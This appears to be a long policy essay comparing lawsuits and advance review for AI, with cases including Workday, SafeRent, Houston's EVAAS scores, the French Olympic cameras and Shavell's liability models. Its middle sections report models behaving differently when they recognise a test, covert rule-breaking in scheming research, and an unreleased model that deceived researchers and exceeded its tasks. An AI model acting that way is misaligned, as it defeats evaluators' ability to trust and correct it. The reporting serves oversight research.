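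On 22 June 2026 Lin ruled that applicants from other states could use California's anti-discrimination law, because Workday had allegedly directed its conduct from its headquarters there. She also let the plaintiffs pursue the claim that the software uses gaps in employment history as a stand-in for disability, Sellers reports, and dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Two weeks later she refused Workday an immediate appeal on whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age-discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

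Evidence has been harder to get than favourable rulings. In January 2026 the plaintiffs told the court that Workday had produced documents late or incomplete, and that they had postponed almost all their depositions (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, 2026). By November more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim, and Workday asked Lin to break up the collective and to refuse nationwide classes for the other claims.

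Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, that each decides whether to switch on the AI features and how to set them, and that there is no evidence the features scored most of the 15,000 applicants. It also says that applicants report the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison shows less than Workday suggests, because people join such a suit after being unsuccessful and so will report rejection from both kinds of employer whatever the software did. A fair test would need data on everyone who applied, including those who got interviews.

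Workday's point about age is more damaging. The company says the data from discovery do not include applicants' ages, and the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age or give an opinion on causation. Without ages, nobody can do the four-fifths comparison for an age claim. An expert might estimate them from graduation dates or career length, but Workday would dispute the estimates.

According to court filings, about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through Workday's software. That figure does not separate the AI's recommendations from recruiters' own rejections. Workday denies discriminating and says it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups. The test results may be the best evidence anyone has, but a jury may never see them. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

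### The SafeRent settlement

Tenants got further against SafeRent Solutions, which scores rental applicants for landlords. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for an apartment in 2021 with a housing voucher that would have covered most of the rent, and with proof that she had paid her previous landlord on time for years. The management company rejected her because of her SafeRent score. She and another tenant sued in 2022, arguing that the score worked against Black and Hispanic renters because it counted credit history and debts unrelated to rent but ignored housing vouchers.

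SafeRent argued, much as Workday later would, that landlords made the decisions, but in July 2023 Judge Angel Kelley let the fair-housing claim go ahead. The company settled without admitting fault, and the court approved the deal in November 2024. SafeRent paid about $2.3 million and agreed that for five years it would not score applicants who use vouchers unless independent experts had validated the model.

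The tenants' suit survived the motion to dismiss largely on general statistics about credit scores and voucher use among Black and Hispanic households, not on SafeRent's own results. Nobody publicly established how many reliable tenants were turned away because of their scores, and the settlement did not depend on that number. It removed the score for voucher holders, for whom it was least likely to be informative because a voucher guarantees much of the rent.

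### Houston's secret scores

In 2014 the Houston Federation of Teachers and several of its members sued the Houston school district under Section 1983, without needing to show an error rate. The district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical model owned by the software company SAS, which estimated how much each teacher had raised her pupils' test results. It used low scores as a ground for ending contracts.

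The teachers argued that the scores were too inaccurate to use. This argument failed because a public employer's policy generally needs only a rational connection to its purpose, and a crude measure can have one. They also argued that the government may not take away a teacher's contract without a fair procedure, and that a procedure is not fair if she can't check the evidence against her. SAS treated its program as a trade secret. Even the teachers' expert, who had limited access to it, could not reproduce the scores, and the district admitted that it did not verify them. The district also would not promptly correct a wrong score, because rerunning the model would have changed everyone else's.

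In May 2017 Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith held that this claim could go to trial. He did not order SAS to disclose its program, reasoning that if a public body cannot use a secret method fairly, the remedy is to stop using it for such decisions and let the company keep its secret. In a settlement that October, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal fees. It had let its contract with SAS lapse the year before.

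Smith's reasoning applied to all the teachers, whether or not their scores were accurate, because they all faced the same secrecy. People who lost public benefits because of an algorithm have sued on similar grounds. But the argument works only against public bodies, so it could not have helped Mobley or Louis.

### Suing before anyone is hurt

A federal court will hear only a claimant with an actual or imminent injury, even if the defect is visible in a system's rules, as it was in Houston. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a man whom police had choked during a traffic stop could seek damages but not an order against chokeholds, because he could not show that they were likely to choke him again. Robert Williams got new face recognition rules in Detroit because the city agreed to them. If he had asked a judge to order them, the judge might well have refused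 for the same reason.

Even a plaintiff who faces imminent injury must prove enough to defeat the whole scheme. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) shows how much proof that can require, even under the looser test for free-speech claims. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 restricting how large platforms remove or demote users' posts, and trade associations including NetChoice challenged both laws on their face. One federal appeals court largely sided with the associations and another with Texas. The Supreme Court set aside both decisions because neither court had worked out everything the laws covered. The argument had centred on feeds such as Facebook's, but the laws might also reach direct messages, email, payment services or ride-hailing apps. The lower courts had to identify the laws' full range of applications, decide which were unconstitutional, and weigh those against the constitutional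 ones.

The justices were wary of facial challenges because they invite courts to guess how officials will apply a law and to strike it down based on that guess. Courts would have a lot to guess about with AI. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that the constitutional answer might change if a platform simply handed moderation to an AI tool, because it would then be unclear whether a person had made an expressive choice.

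If a resident sues over a city's face recognition system before police have used it to arrest anyone, the ordinary test from *Salerno* requires her to show that no use of it could be lawful, even a search for a murderer in which police have a sharp photograph and plenty of other evidence. She would almost certainly lose. The French deputies who challenged the Olympic cameras in 2023 did not have to show this or identify a victim.

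### The federal retreat since 2025

Federal agencies used to support some of these suits. The Justice Department backed the SafeRent tenants in 2023. The EEOC backed Mobley when Workday tried to have his case dismissed, citing guidance on AI and unequal effects that the agency later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

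On 23 April 2025 President Trump directed agencies by executive order to give disparate-impact enforcement the lowest priority the law allows. The EEOC then set out, by the end of September, to close its pending charges that relied only on unequal effects. In December the Justice Department repealed its own rules against unintentional discrimination by organisations it funds.

The order's main argument is that employers who fear liability for any statistical gap will start hiring by race to avoid one. That risk is real for software, because an engineer can easily shift one group's scores to narrow the gap. Title VII has expressly prohibited adjusting test scores this way since 1991. But a gap alone does not make an employer liable, because the employer can still defend a screening method that predicts job performance. Employers that have never checked whether their software does this are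 most at risk.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so private suits continue. Mobley's began after the EEOC had turned him down. But applicants have lost an investigator with powers they lack. The EEOC can demand an employer's records before anyone sues, and it can sue for a whole group without asking a judge to certify a class, so it would avoid much of the fight over who belongs in the Workday collective. It can also sue even when applicants have agreed to take disputes to private arbitration. Applicants who hear nothing back usually can't tell whether software scored them, and a federal agency is now less likely to find out for them.

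States have taken over some of this work. In July 2025, Massachusetts's attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over allegations that it had failed to test its automated lending models for unequal effects. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules that December. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October 2026 a Connecticut law has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Judge Lin's June ruling could reach further than any of these, because many companies that sell AI software are based in California. If other judges agree with her, rejected applicants anywhere in the country could sue them under California law.

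## How well can anyone predict what an AI system will do in use?

Workday says it rigorously tests its hiring software for bias. Europol cited an accuracy of 99.8% for its face-matching model, and the Constitutional Council relied on officials to keep the Olympic camera software fair. Advance review depends on assurances like these, which can prove wrong. An error may be too rare to appear in a test, or conditions in use may differ from those in the laboratory. People may put the system to a new use, or an update may change it. Some recent models also behave differently when they recognise a test. More testing helps with rare errors but does little about uses no one has thought of yet.

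### How many tests a rare error needs

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in a fraction p of its conversations, and testers run n independent conversations. The chance that none of them contains dangerous advice is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for a small p is close to e^(−np). Testers who see no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would make that result less than 5% likely. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the limit is about p = 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

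If testers see no failures in 1,000 conversations, they can rule out only failure rates above 3 in 1,000. To rule out a harm that occurs once in 100,000 uses, they need 300,000 conversations without a failure, or about 474,000 if one failure turns up. At that rate, a product used ten million times would produce about 100 cases of the harm, but a test of 10,000 conversations would miss it nine times out of ten.

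These numbers are daunting for a camera that has to spot real fires, but less so for a chatbot, because a computer can run and grade 300,000 conversations fairly cheaply. Testers can also focus on the cases where they expect trouble. If the dangerous advice arises only with suicidal users, who account for one conversation in a thousand, then an overall rate of 1 in 100,000 is 1 in 100 among them, and 300 clean test conversations are enough. But testers have to know in advance which users to imitate and then imitate them well, which is hard when the harm builds up over months of messages, as Megan Garcia says it did with her son.

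A perfect score on a handful of cases can be misleading. During the 2024 Olympics, the French railway company SNCF reported that all five overcrowding alerts from its camera software were correct. Software whose alerts are wrong 45% of the time would still get five out of five right about one time in twenty.

### Who evaluated the Olympic cameras, and how

The SNCF's figures come from the evaluation required by the 2023 Olympic law, the Comité d’évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d’images légalement collectées* (2025). The committee had two groups. One consisted of deputies, senators, a mayor and experts in data protection, technology and civil liberties. The other represented the services involved, including the Paris police, the SNCF and the RATP, which runs the Paris metro.

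The committee began work in February 2024, after the interior ministry had written the technical specifications and chosen the suppliers. Its members visited control rooms from March 2024 to January 2025, starting with a Depeche Mode concert, and talked to video operators, suppliers and campaigners. They relied on the organisations using the software for figures, and each organisation devised its own indicators. The Paris police compiled no statistics during the Olympics, saying that officers were not yet familiar enough with the software. Most of the evidence came from organisations that wanted to keep the system, which makes the unflattering results more credible.

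Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025), in *Rapport d'information*, a report for the Senate, count 47 deployments at about 30 events, with some 800 cameras and a total cost of about €0.9 million. The police, the SNCF and the RATP all used a program from Wintics. Only the town of Cannes tried a different one, from Videtics, and a third supplier's program never ran.

### From the laboratory to the station

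Before the ministry bought anything, France's national testing laboratory tested five competing programs in two rounds, using images the ministry had made for the purpose. Conditions in real stations and streets differed from those in the test images. The programs had been trained on clips in which people appeared at a certain size, so their accuracy varied with the distance from the camera. They also made more mistakes when cameras were mounted high up, where operators like to put them to keep them out of reach of thieves and vandals.

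Technicians had calibrated the system in fine weather, but heavy rain fell at the start of the Games, and operators had to switch some cameras off. The software worked much worse at night, and better in corridors than in open spaces. Because camera images are flat, someone standing safely on a platform could appear to be on the track. At Vaires-sur-Marne, an Olympic site east of Paris, branches moving in the wind and passing insects set off intrusion alerts.

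A laboratory has to show a detector many fires and weapons to measure how well it finds them, but a street rarely contains any. Suppose a detector wrongly reports a gun in one scene out of 10,000, and a real gun appears in one scene out of a million. The detector would be right 99.99% of the time but would still raise about 100 false alarms for every real gun. During the Cannes film festival, the town's software raised 37,194 alerts of all kinds. Staff reviewed 25,639 of them, and none required sending an officer.

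### Results by task

| Task | User and period | Alerts | False | Useful to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to a forbidden area | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 324 (21%) | 11 |
| Overcrowding | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 41 (12%) | 1 |
| Abandoned objects | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 151 (78%) | 2 |
| Abandoned objects | SNCF, Olympics | 270 | 168 (62%) | 21 |
| Overcrowding | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 42 (10%) | Not given by task |
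| Movement in the wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0 | Not given by task |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 3 (43%) | Not given by task |

Across all tasks, the police found 55 of their alerts useful. An alert could be technically correct but useless, such as one triggered by a maintenance worker in a tunnel open only to maintenance workers.

The SNCF's abandoned-object alerts show both problems. Of the 168 false alerts, 94 were caused by station furniture and 35 by reflections, puddles or changes of light. Of the 102 correct alerts, 81 were for cleaning equipment and similar items, which left 21 that an operator would want to see. The software also sometimes mistook people who were sitting or keeping still for objects, and the committee mentions homeless people in particular.

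The programs were worst at detecting fires and falls. They mistook car headlights, emergency beacons, illuminated signs and fountains at sunrise for fires. The Paris police stopped trying to detect falls after the calibration phase because the software confused a person on the ground with anything of similar size. In Cannes, it once reported the pavement as a fallen person.

Some of the better results depended heavily on the settings. The RATP set the speed threshold for crowd surges so high that it received no surge alerts during the Games. A strict threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more real events, and users hardly ever measured how many. Measuring this requires someone to watch the same footage without the software and compare the results. The committee asked several times for checks on a sample, but only some users made any, and only occasionally. The SNCF reviewed its incident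 log and found no incident that the software should have caught, which could mean that the software missed nothing or that no such incidents occurred. The committee would have liked staff to test the software by abandoning a bag or simulating a fire in front of the cameras. The evaluation therefore shows how often alerts were wrong, but not how often the software missed a fire, a weapon or a fall.

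Alerts led to very few interventions. Dumont and de La Gontrie count one by the Paris police and seven by the SNCF, mostly for people in forbidden areas. The committee attributes this to the large number of police at every site during the Games, who saw most things for themselves. The software might be more useful on an ordinary night with fewer officers, if someone is free to respond. The two senators concluded that the results were too limited to justify either keeping the system permanently or abandoning it.

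The findings also describe programs the state bought in 2023. The committee expected the next generation, which combines language models with models that interpret images, to perform very well and to be hard to regulate. The fact that the older programs confused a bench with a suitcase in 2024 is poor evidence of what a camera system bought today would do.

### How the Council's safeguards fared

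The prohibitions were respected in use. The committee found that the programs used no facial recognition or biometric data, though it acknowledged a dispute over whether detecting silhouettes comes close to doing so. Alerts only told an operator where to look, and a person decided what to do. The committee saw no use of the system for purposes outside the law. The CNIL made nine inspections and told the senators that the uses it had seen were ones the law allowed, although its files were still open. The Council could secure all this by reviewing the law's text, because anyone can check whether a program has a face recognition function.

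Safeguards that required someone to act at the right moment worked less well. The Council had relied on the right to challenge a prefect's authorisation before an urgent-applications judge. The Paris police published the authorisation for the start of the Olympics five days after they began using the software, so until then there was no published decision to challenge. France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseure des droits, has proposed publishing authorisations 48 hours before each event.

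The Conseil constitutionnel also relied on a system for preventing and correcting bias and errors, and concluded that people would remain in control of how the software developed. The ministry had excluded programs that learn while in use, which fits the Council's 2018 ruling on algorithms that revise their own rules. Because of this exclusion, a mistake spotted in a station persisted until the supplier retrained the program. Suppliers improved their programs after complaints but were able to install only some of the improvements on the system used at the Games. Operators could see what kind of event an alert concerned but not which part of the image had triggered it, which made errors harder to diagnose.

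The mistakes about homeless people are the clearest case of a harm that nobody had named in 2023. The deputies had warned of discrimination in general terms, and the Council had pointed to the safeguard against bias, but neither considered that a program looking for unattended luggage might pick out people sitting on a station floor. The committee found no discriminatory use of the system, and the operators denied any bias, but no one counted errors by the kind of person affected. A single mistaken alert does little damage if the operator glances at the screen and moves on. However, the same people would attract such alerts repeatedly, and the trial's later extension to the surroundings of buildings gives the software more time to make these mistakes.

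The Council also did not consider how useless alerts affect operators. The committee notes that too many such alerts waste operators' time and destroy their trust in the system. Operators who get used to ignoring alerts may also ignore one about a real fire.

### Medical software after clearance

Medical devices offer a larger sample, because the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared many that contain AI. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Patel and colleagues (2025) linked 60 of 950 such devices to 182 recalls and found none for the other 890. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, and wrong diagnoses or measurements were the most common cause. Most of the recalled devices had reached the market without a clinical trial, since the usual route requires a maker to show only that its device is substantially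 equivalent to one already on sale. These counts include only faults that somebody noticed and reported, so they are a minimum.

A device can work as its maker described and still not help. In 1998, the Food and Drug Administration first approved software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, and American hospitals used it for years. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared more than 600,000 screenings. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, a difference that chance could explain.

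Newer software has done much better in a test of the same kind. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, Hernström and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned half of them to AI-supported screening. This screening found 29% more cancers than screening without AI and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Researchers could not have deduced either result from the laboratory scores. They had to compare women screened with the software to women screened without it, which the evaluators of the French cameras could not do.

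### New uses and new versions

Even from an excellent trial, reviewers learn only about the use that took place in it. Chatellier (2026), in *Flock, l’entreprise de surveillance au cœur des controverses aux Etats-Unis*, an article for the CNIL's research laboratory, describes how the American company Flock Safety began in 2017, after repeated car break-ins near the home of its co-founder, Garrett Langley. The police had told him that they could do nothing without number plates. Flock now has a network of 120,000 cameras that read plates and track vehicles, and police forces across the country have linked them. Chatellier reports that cases of misuse multiplied in 2026. A reviewer who approved one town's cameras would not have been assessing the national network they became part of.

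A product can also already include the feature that makes a new use possible. French police searched recorded footage with a program called BriefCam, which included face recognition. The police said they did not use that feature, but according to the Comité d'évaluation, the CNIL learned of one case in which investigators had. In December 2024 the regulator ordered the interior ministry and six municipalities to correct breaches in their use of the program.

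Makers of general-purpose models can change the product and its tests within weeks of release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On 22 September it corrected the model's published scores on HealthBench, a set of test conversations about health, because it had set up the test wrongly. The same day, it noted that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. A regulator who had read only the original documents would have had outdated information by the end of the month.

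### Models that recognise a test

Testing is reliable only if a system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. Volkswagen engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and cut the pollution from diesel cars only during the test. Language models can also come to behave differently during tests, even though nobody has programmed them to, because the text they learn from includes descriptions of tests.

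Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model would identify the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that recognizing a test can change how a model behaves. Models took covert actions, such as hiding that they had broken a rule, less often when their written reasoning mentioned being tested, and more often when the researchers removed such remarks.

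Running more tests doesn't solve this. The rule of three assumes that test conversations are a fair sample of real ones, so even 300,000 clean results mean little if the model can distinguish tests from real use. Testers can make their conversations more realistic, or look inside the model for signals that it has recognized a test and suppress them. Developers can also keep monitoring the model after release. Lawsuit records have an advantage here because they can include real conversations, such as Adam Raine's messages to ChatGPT, which gave the model no reason to treat them as a test.

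### A model that failed before release

Testing in advance can still work, as a recent case at OpenAI shows. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had fallen short on safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to handle tasks without human help much better. In internal tests, however, the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

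OpenAI already had a procedure for stopping a model. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company's own staff use it, and monitoring of everything such models do during internal use, including their written reasoning.

Testing probably revealed GPT-6.1 Astra's faults because they were common. A model that oversteps its task once in a hundred attempts has about a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 300 trials. Models tend to behave better when they suspect a test, so a bad result like this one is still strong evidence of trouble, though good results are weaker evidence of safety.

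OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself. No American law required this, and a company under more commercial pressure might have set a lower standard. The case shows that an organisation with full access to the model could get the information before release. The Constitutional Council has no such access, and a data protection regulator normally sees only what the applicant submits.

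### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society could control it easily but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, people and businesses depend on it, and controlling it is slow and expensive. He recalled a British royal commission in the early twentieth century that thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

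Collingridge doubted that society could forecast better, so he advised making decisions that are easy to reverse, keeping alternatives alive and watching for mistakes while they are still easy to fix. The French camera trial followed this advice on paper, with an end date, a modest budget and an evaluation, but reversing it has proved harder than the law suggested. After the Constitutional Council struck out a first extension on procedural grounds, Parliament revived the trial and later widened it, although the evaluation had found little operational benefit. Its defenders can argue that the Games were an unusual test and that a longer trial would teach more. That is reasonable once, but the same argument could be made after every disappointing trial.

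Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, object that the dilemma exaggerates how little anyone knows at the start, because a technology's purposes are often visible early. The cases in France support them. It was clear in advance that Nice's software would scan everyone at the school gates, however accurate it was, and the text of the drone law allowed surveillance for trivial offences. Reviewers can identify intrusions that are part of the design without a forecast, but they need one for error rates and for the effects of a chatbot on a lonely teenager.

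Software also weakens the other half of the dilemma, because makers that keep control of their product can change it after release. Tesla could change the alerts in two million cars with an update, and OpenAI added parental controls within weeks of the Raine lawsuit. But a company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't recall the copies that others have downloaded. Flock is somewhere in between, since some customers have ended their contracts, but each has to decide for itself, and the rest of the network goes on sharing what its cameras record.

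## When does economic theory favour rules in advance, and when lawsuits?

A company that controls its software can repair a fault after the first lawsuit. Whether society should wait for that lawsuit depends on how much harm happens first, and on whether the prospect of paying damages makes the company careful beforehand. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, mostly for car accidents, new drugs and hazardous waste. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave the best-known answer in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984).

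He judges the options by total cost, meaning the money people spend on precautions plus the harm that still happens. A precaution is worth taking if it prevents more harm than it costs. He then asks whether companies will take the worthwhile precautions and skip the others when they face lawsuits, a rule or both.

### Shavell's four conditions

Lawsuits work better when the people who run an activity know more about its risks than any authority does. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell gives the example of a man felling a tree in his backyard. No regulator could know how likely the tree is to hit a neighbour's garage, but the man can judge this, and he will take care if he has to pay for the damage. Rules work better when everyone knows the risk, as with speeding past a school, or when only specialists understand it.

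The second condition is whether the injurer can pay. A firm with $400,000 in assets has no more to lose from a $10 million accident than from a $400,000 one, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger one.

For lawsuits to deter harm, victims must also be likely to sue. They may each lose too little to make suing worthwhile, fall ill so late that the evidence has gone, or be unable to tell who harmed them. Shavell gives the example of lung cancer, which might come from a workplace, from medical X-rays or from neither.

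Administrative cost, the last condition, usually favours lawsuits, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while a regulator has to check both careful and careless firms. Donald Wittman made this kind of cost central to the comparison in 1977. The state can monitor what people put into an activity, such as a driver's speed, or what comes out of it, such as a crash, and he argued that much depends on which is cheaper to observe. Shavell returned to the subject in a draft, *Negligence v. Regulation* (2011). If a thousand firms each have a 0.5% chance of an accident, courts have to investigate the care taken by only about five of them. An inspector has to visit all thousand, or visit a sample and fine offenders more heavily.

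With AI, this last advantage can shift from lawsuits to review in advance. Hundreds of millions of people use the same few OpenAI models, so one regulator could examine a model once, while courts hear much the same evidence from one family after another. Workday's case is closer to that of the man with the tree. Each of its customers chooses its own settings, so checking the software in advance would reveal little about any one employer.

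### An $8,000 precaution

Suppose a firm's product has a 2% chance of causing $1 million of harm, and a precaution costing $8,000 would cut that chance to 0.5%. The precaution prevents $15,000 of harm on average (1.5% of $1 million), so the firm ought to take it. Suppose the firm must also pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was. If every victim sues and the firm can pay, the precaution saves the firm $15,000 on average, and nobody needs to order it to spend the $8,000.

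| Situation | What the precaution saves the firm | Does the firm take it? |
|---|---|---|
| Every victim sues; the firm can pay in full | $15,000 | Yes |
| 40% of victims sue; the firm can pay in full | $6,000 | No |
| Every victim sues; the firm has only $400,000 | $6,000 | No |
| 40% sue and the firm has only $400,000 | $2,400 | No |

In Shavell's notation, the firm chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise x + p(x)·q·min(h, y). Here p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, q is the chance of a suit, h is the harm and y is the firm's assets. The socially best level of care minimises x + p(x)·h. The two expressions are the same only if q is 1 and the firm's assets cover the harm.

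Liability doesn't have to be perfect, though. The firm takes the precaution if q times the amount it can pay exceeds about $533,000, so it would be enough for 54% of victims to sue a solvent firm. Below that threshold, the firm saves $8,000 by skipping the precaution, but the public suffers $15,000 of extra expected harm, leaving society $7,000 worse off. Courts could make up for the missing suits with higher damages. If 40% of victims sue, awards of $2.5 million would restore the full $15,000 incentive, but not for a firm that can't pay even $1 million.

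A regulator can require the precaution even if victims wouldn't sue or the firm couldn't pay damages. But the regulator may overestimate the benefit. Suppose the precaution cuts the chance of harm only from 2% to 1.5%, and so prevents $5,000 of expected harm. A regulator who believes it prevents $15,000 will still require it, and each firm will spend $3,000 more than the harm it prevents. A firm that knows the true figure and faces lawsuits will rightly skip the precaution, even if every victim sues.

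When lawsuits are rare or firms are too poor to pay damages, liability produces too little care. A uniform rule can produce too much care in some firms and too little in others. Which error costs more depends on the mix of firms. Suppose a rule requires a precaution costing $8,000, and the regulator cannot tell the firms where it would prevent $15,000 of harm from those where it would prevent $5,000. If lawsuits are too weak to change any firm's behaviour, the rule gains $7,000 at each of the more dangerous firms and loses $3,000 at each of the others. It therefore has a net benefit if more than 30% of firms are the dangerous kind, even if most firms should not have to take the precaution.

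Shavell worked through a larger example, in which accidents cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. A regulator who can't tell the parties apart does best to make each spend $86.12 on care, which is too much for anyone who would cause less than $55,000 of harm and too little for anyone who would cause more. Lawsuits worked better than this rule when 90% of victims sued and injurers had $80,000 in assets, and also when 65% sued and injurers had $70,000. The rule worked better when 50% sued and injurers had $60,000.

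Using both rules and lawsuits was better still in the first two cases, with required spending of only $70 and $76. The regulator can set a lower minimum because the threat of a suit leads the more dangerous parties to spend more than the minimum. In the third case the threat was too weak to have this effect on anyone, so lawsuits added nothing.

### Firms that cannot pay

Governments have other ways to deal with the firm that has only $400,000. Shavell (2005) examines two, minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance. American law already imposes similar requirements on drivers and on businesses that handle hazardous waste.

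In the example, insurance solves the problem if the insurer can see whether the firm takes the precaution. Leaving aside the insurer's own costs, cover for the full $1 million would cost $20,000 without the precaution and $5,000 with it, so the firm gains $7,000 by spending $8,000 on the precaution. If the insurer can't see whether the firm takes it, it has to charge the same either way. The insured firm then has even less reason to take the precaution than an uninsured one, which could lose its $400,000. A minimum-assets rule avoids this problem but shuts out small firms, including some whose products would do more good than harm.

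Legal scholars disagree about how much this weakens the case for lawsuits. Galle, in *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation*, argues that his colleagues have leaned too far towards control after the event, which can have a prohibitive social cost when the firms causing harm have limited liability. The reply, *In Praise of Some Ex Post Regulation* (2016), includes a part on mandatory insurance.

Insurance is harder to apply to AI than to lorries. An insurer can check a lorry's brakes, but to price cover for a chatbot it would need to know how often the chatbot will cause harm. Like everyone else, it would have trouble measuring rare errors and testing models that recognise tests. But an insurer has a stronger incentive than a regulator to judge the risk accurately, because it loses its own money when it is wrong.

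### When nobody knows what a court will demand

The firm in the example paid for all the harm it caused. Under negligence law, it would pay only if it had been careless. If it knows exactly what precaution a court will require, it has a strong incentive to take it, because doing so removes all $20,000 of its expected damages rather than just $15,000. It would still break even if only 40% of victims sued.

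Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, asked what happens when a firm does not know how much care a court will require. Taking more care benefits the firm by preventing some accidents and by making a court less likely to find it careless if one happens anyway.

Suppose the law is so unsettled that the firm has an even chance of losing whether or not it takes the $8,000 precaution. Its expected damages are $10,000 without the precaution and $2,500 with it. The precaution costs more than the $7,500 it would save in damages, so the firm skips it, even though every victim sues and the firm could pay them all.

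Milder doubt has the opposite effect. Suppose the firm has taken the precaution, and a second one would cost $2,000 and cut the chance of harm from 0.5% to 0.4%. The second precaution is wasteful because it prevents only $1,000 of expected harm. But if it also cuts the firm's chance of losing in court from 50% to 5%, the firm's expected damages fall from $2,500 to $200, so the firm will buy it.

A minimum rule therefore helps when the law is very unclear and makes things worse when firms already take too much care. Kolstad and his colleagues also found that the minimum should be below the ideal level of care. Firms know that courts won't accept less than the minimum and may well require more, so they do more than the minimum. They would then take too much care if the minimum were set at the ideal level.

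The same result holds in the published version, Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990). Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) pointed out in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* that the argument needs a mild extra assumption, which they supplied.

This argument matters for AI because, unlike Shavell's, it applies even to a rich company that every victim sues. In 1987 the paper used genetic engineering as its example of a technology whose legal standard could not be foreseen, and car accidents as the opposite case. Chatbots are now in the position genetic engineering was in then, since judges have not yet settled whether a chatbot's words are a product or speech, let alone what a careful maker would do about a suicidal user. Kolstad and his colleagues concede that a court might know just as much as a regulator who sets a minimum standard, but say that the tort system as it exists cannot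 set one.

### Harm that nobody can undo

D'Antoni and Tabbach (2019), in *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, showed that negligence suits alone give an inefficient result when victims can partly avoid the risk and damages compensate them only in part, as with death or serious injury. In these cases, the best policy may combine lawsuits with rules set in advance.

When harm would be permanent, delay also has value because it allows time to learn more, as Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 for the development of wild land. Suppose a new system would bring $30 million in benefits, $4 million of it in the first year, but has a 10% chance of a hidden fault that would do $100 million of permanent damage at the end of that year and end the benefits. Releasing it at once is worth $17.4 million on average. Testing it for a year first, if the test is certain to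 reveal any fault, forfeits the first $4 million but is worth $23.4 million on average, because a faulty system is never released. If the damage were only $5 million and the developer could then withdraw the system, immediate release would be worth $26.9 million on average, more than testing first.

All the value of waiting comes from what people learn in the meantime. With these numbers, even a fairly poor test justifies the delay, because it needs to catch the fault only three times in eight. A year in a regulator's queue without any testing costs $4 million and yields no information. Software that the developer can update or withdraw fits the $5 million case, unless its effects in that first year are irreversible. Published model weights fit the $100 million case if the fault is serious enough.

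### Sarel's verdict on ChatGPT

Law-and-economics scholar Roee Sarel applied Shavell's conditions to ChatGPT at the end of 2023. In *Restraining ChatGPT*, he concluded that AI companies know more about their systems than regulators do, and that regulating a technology that crosses borders is especially expensive. Both points favour lawsuits, and if the companies can pay damages, that does too. Only the chance that companies will not be sued for harm they cause favours regulation.

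He tested this mainly on the case of a lawyer who copies a chatbot's mistake about property law into a brief. The harm in that case is modest, and the victim is a client who knows she has lost. Other cases lead to different conclusions.

| Condition | Points towards lawsuits | Points towards rules in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more | OpenAI had Adam Raine's messages and its own software's warnings about them | The company has underestimated a danger that outside experts recognise |
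| Ability to pay | Tesla can pay for one crash | A start-up, or a disaster that would bankrupt anybody |
| Chance of suit | A death, with the chat logs as evidence | Job applicants or tenants who never learn that software scored them |
| Administrative cost | Thousands of employers using different settings | One model with hundreds of millions of users |

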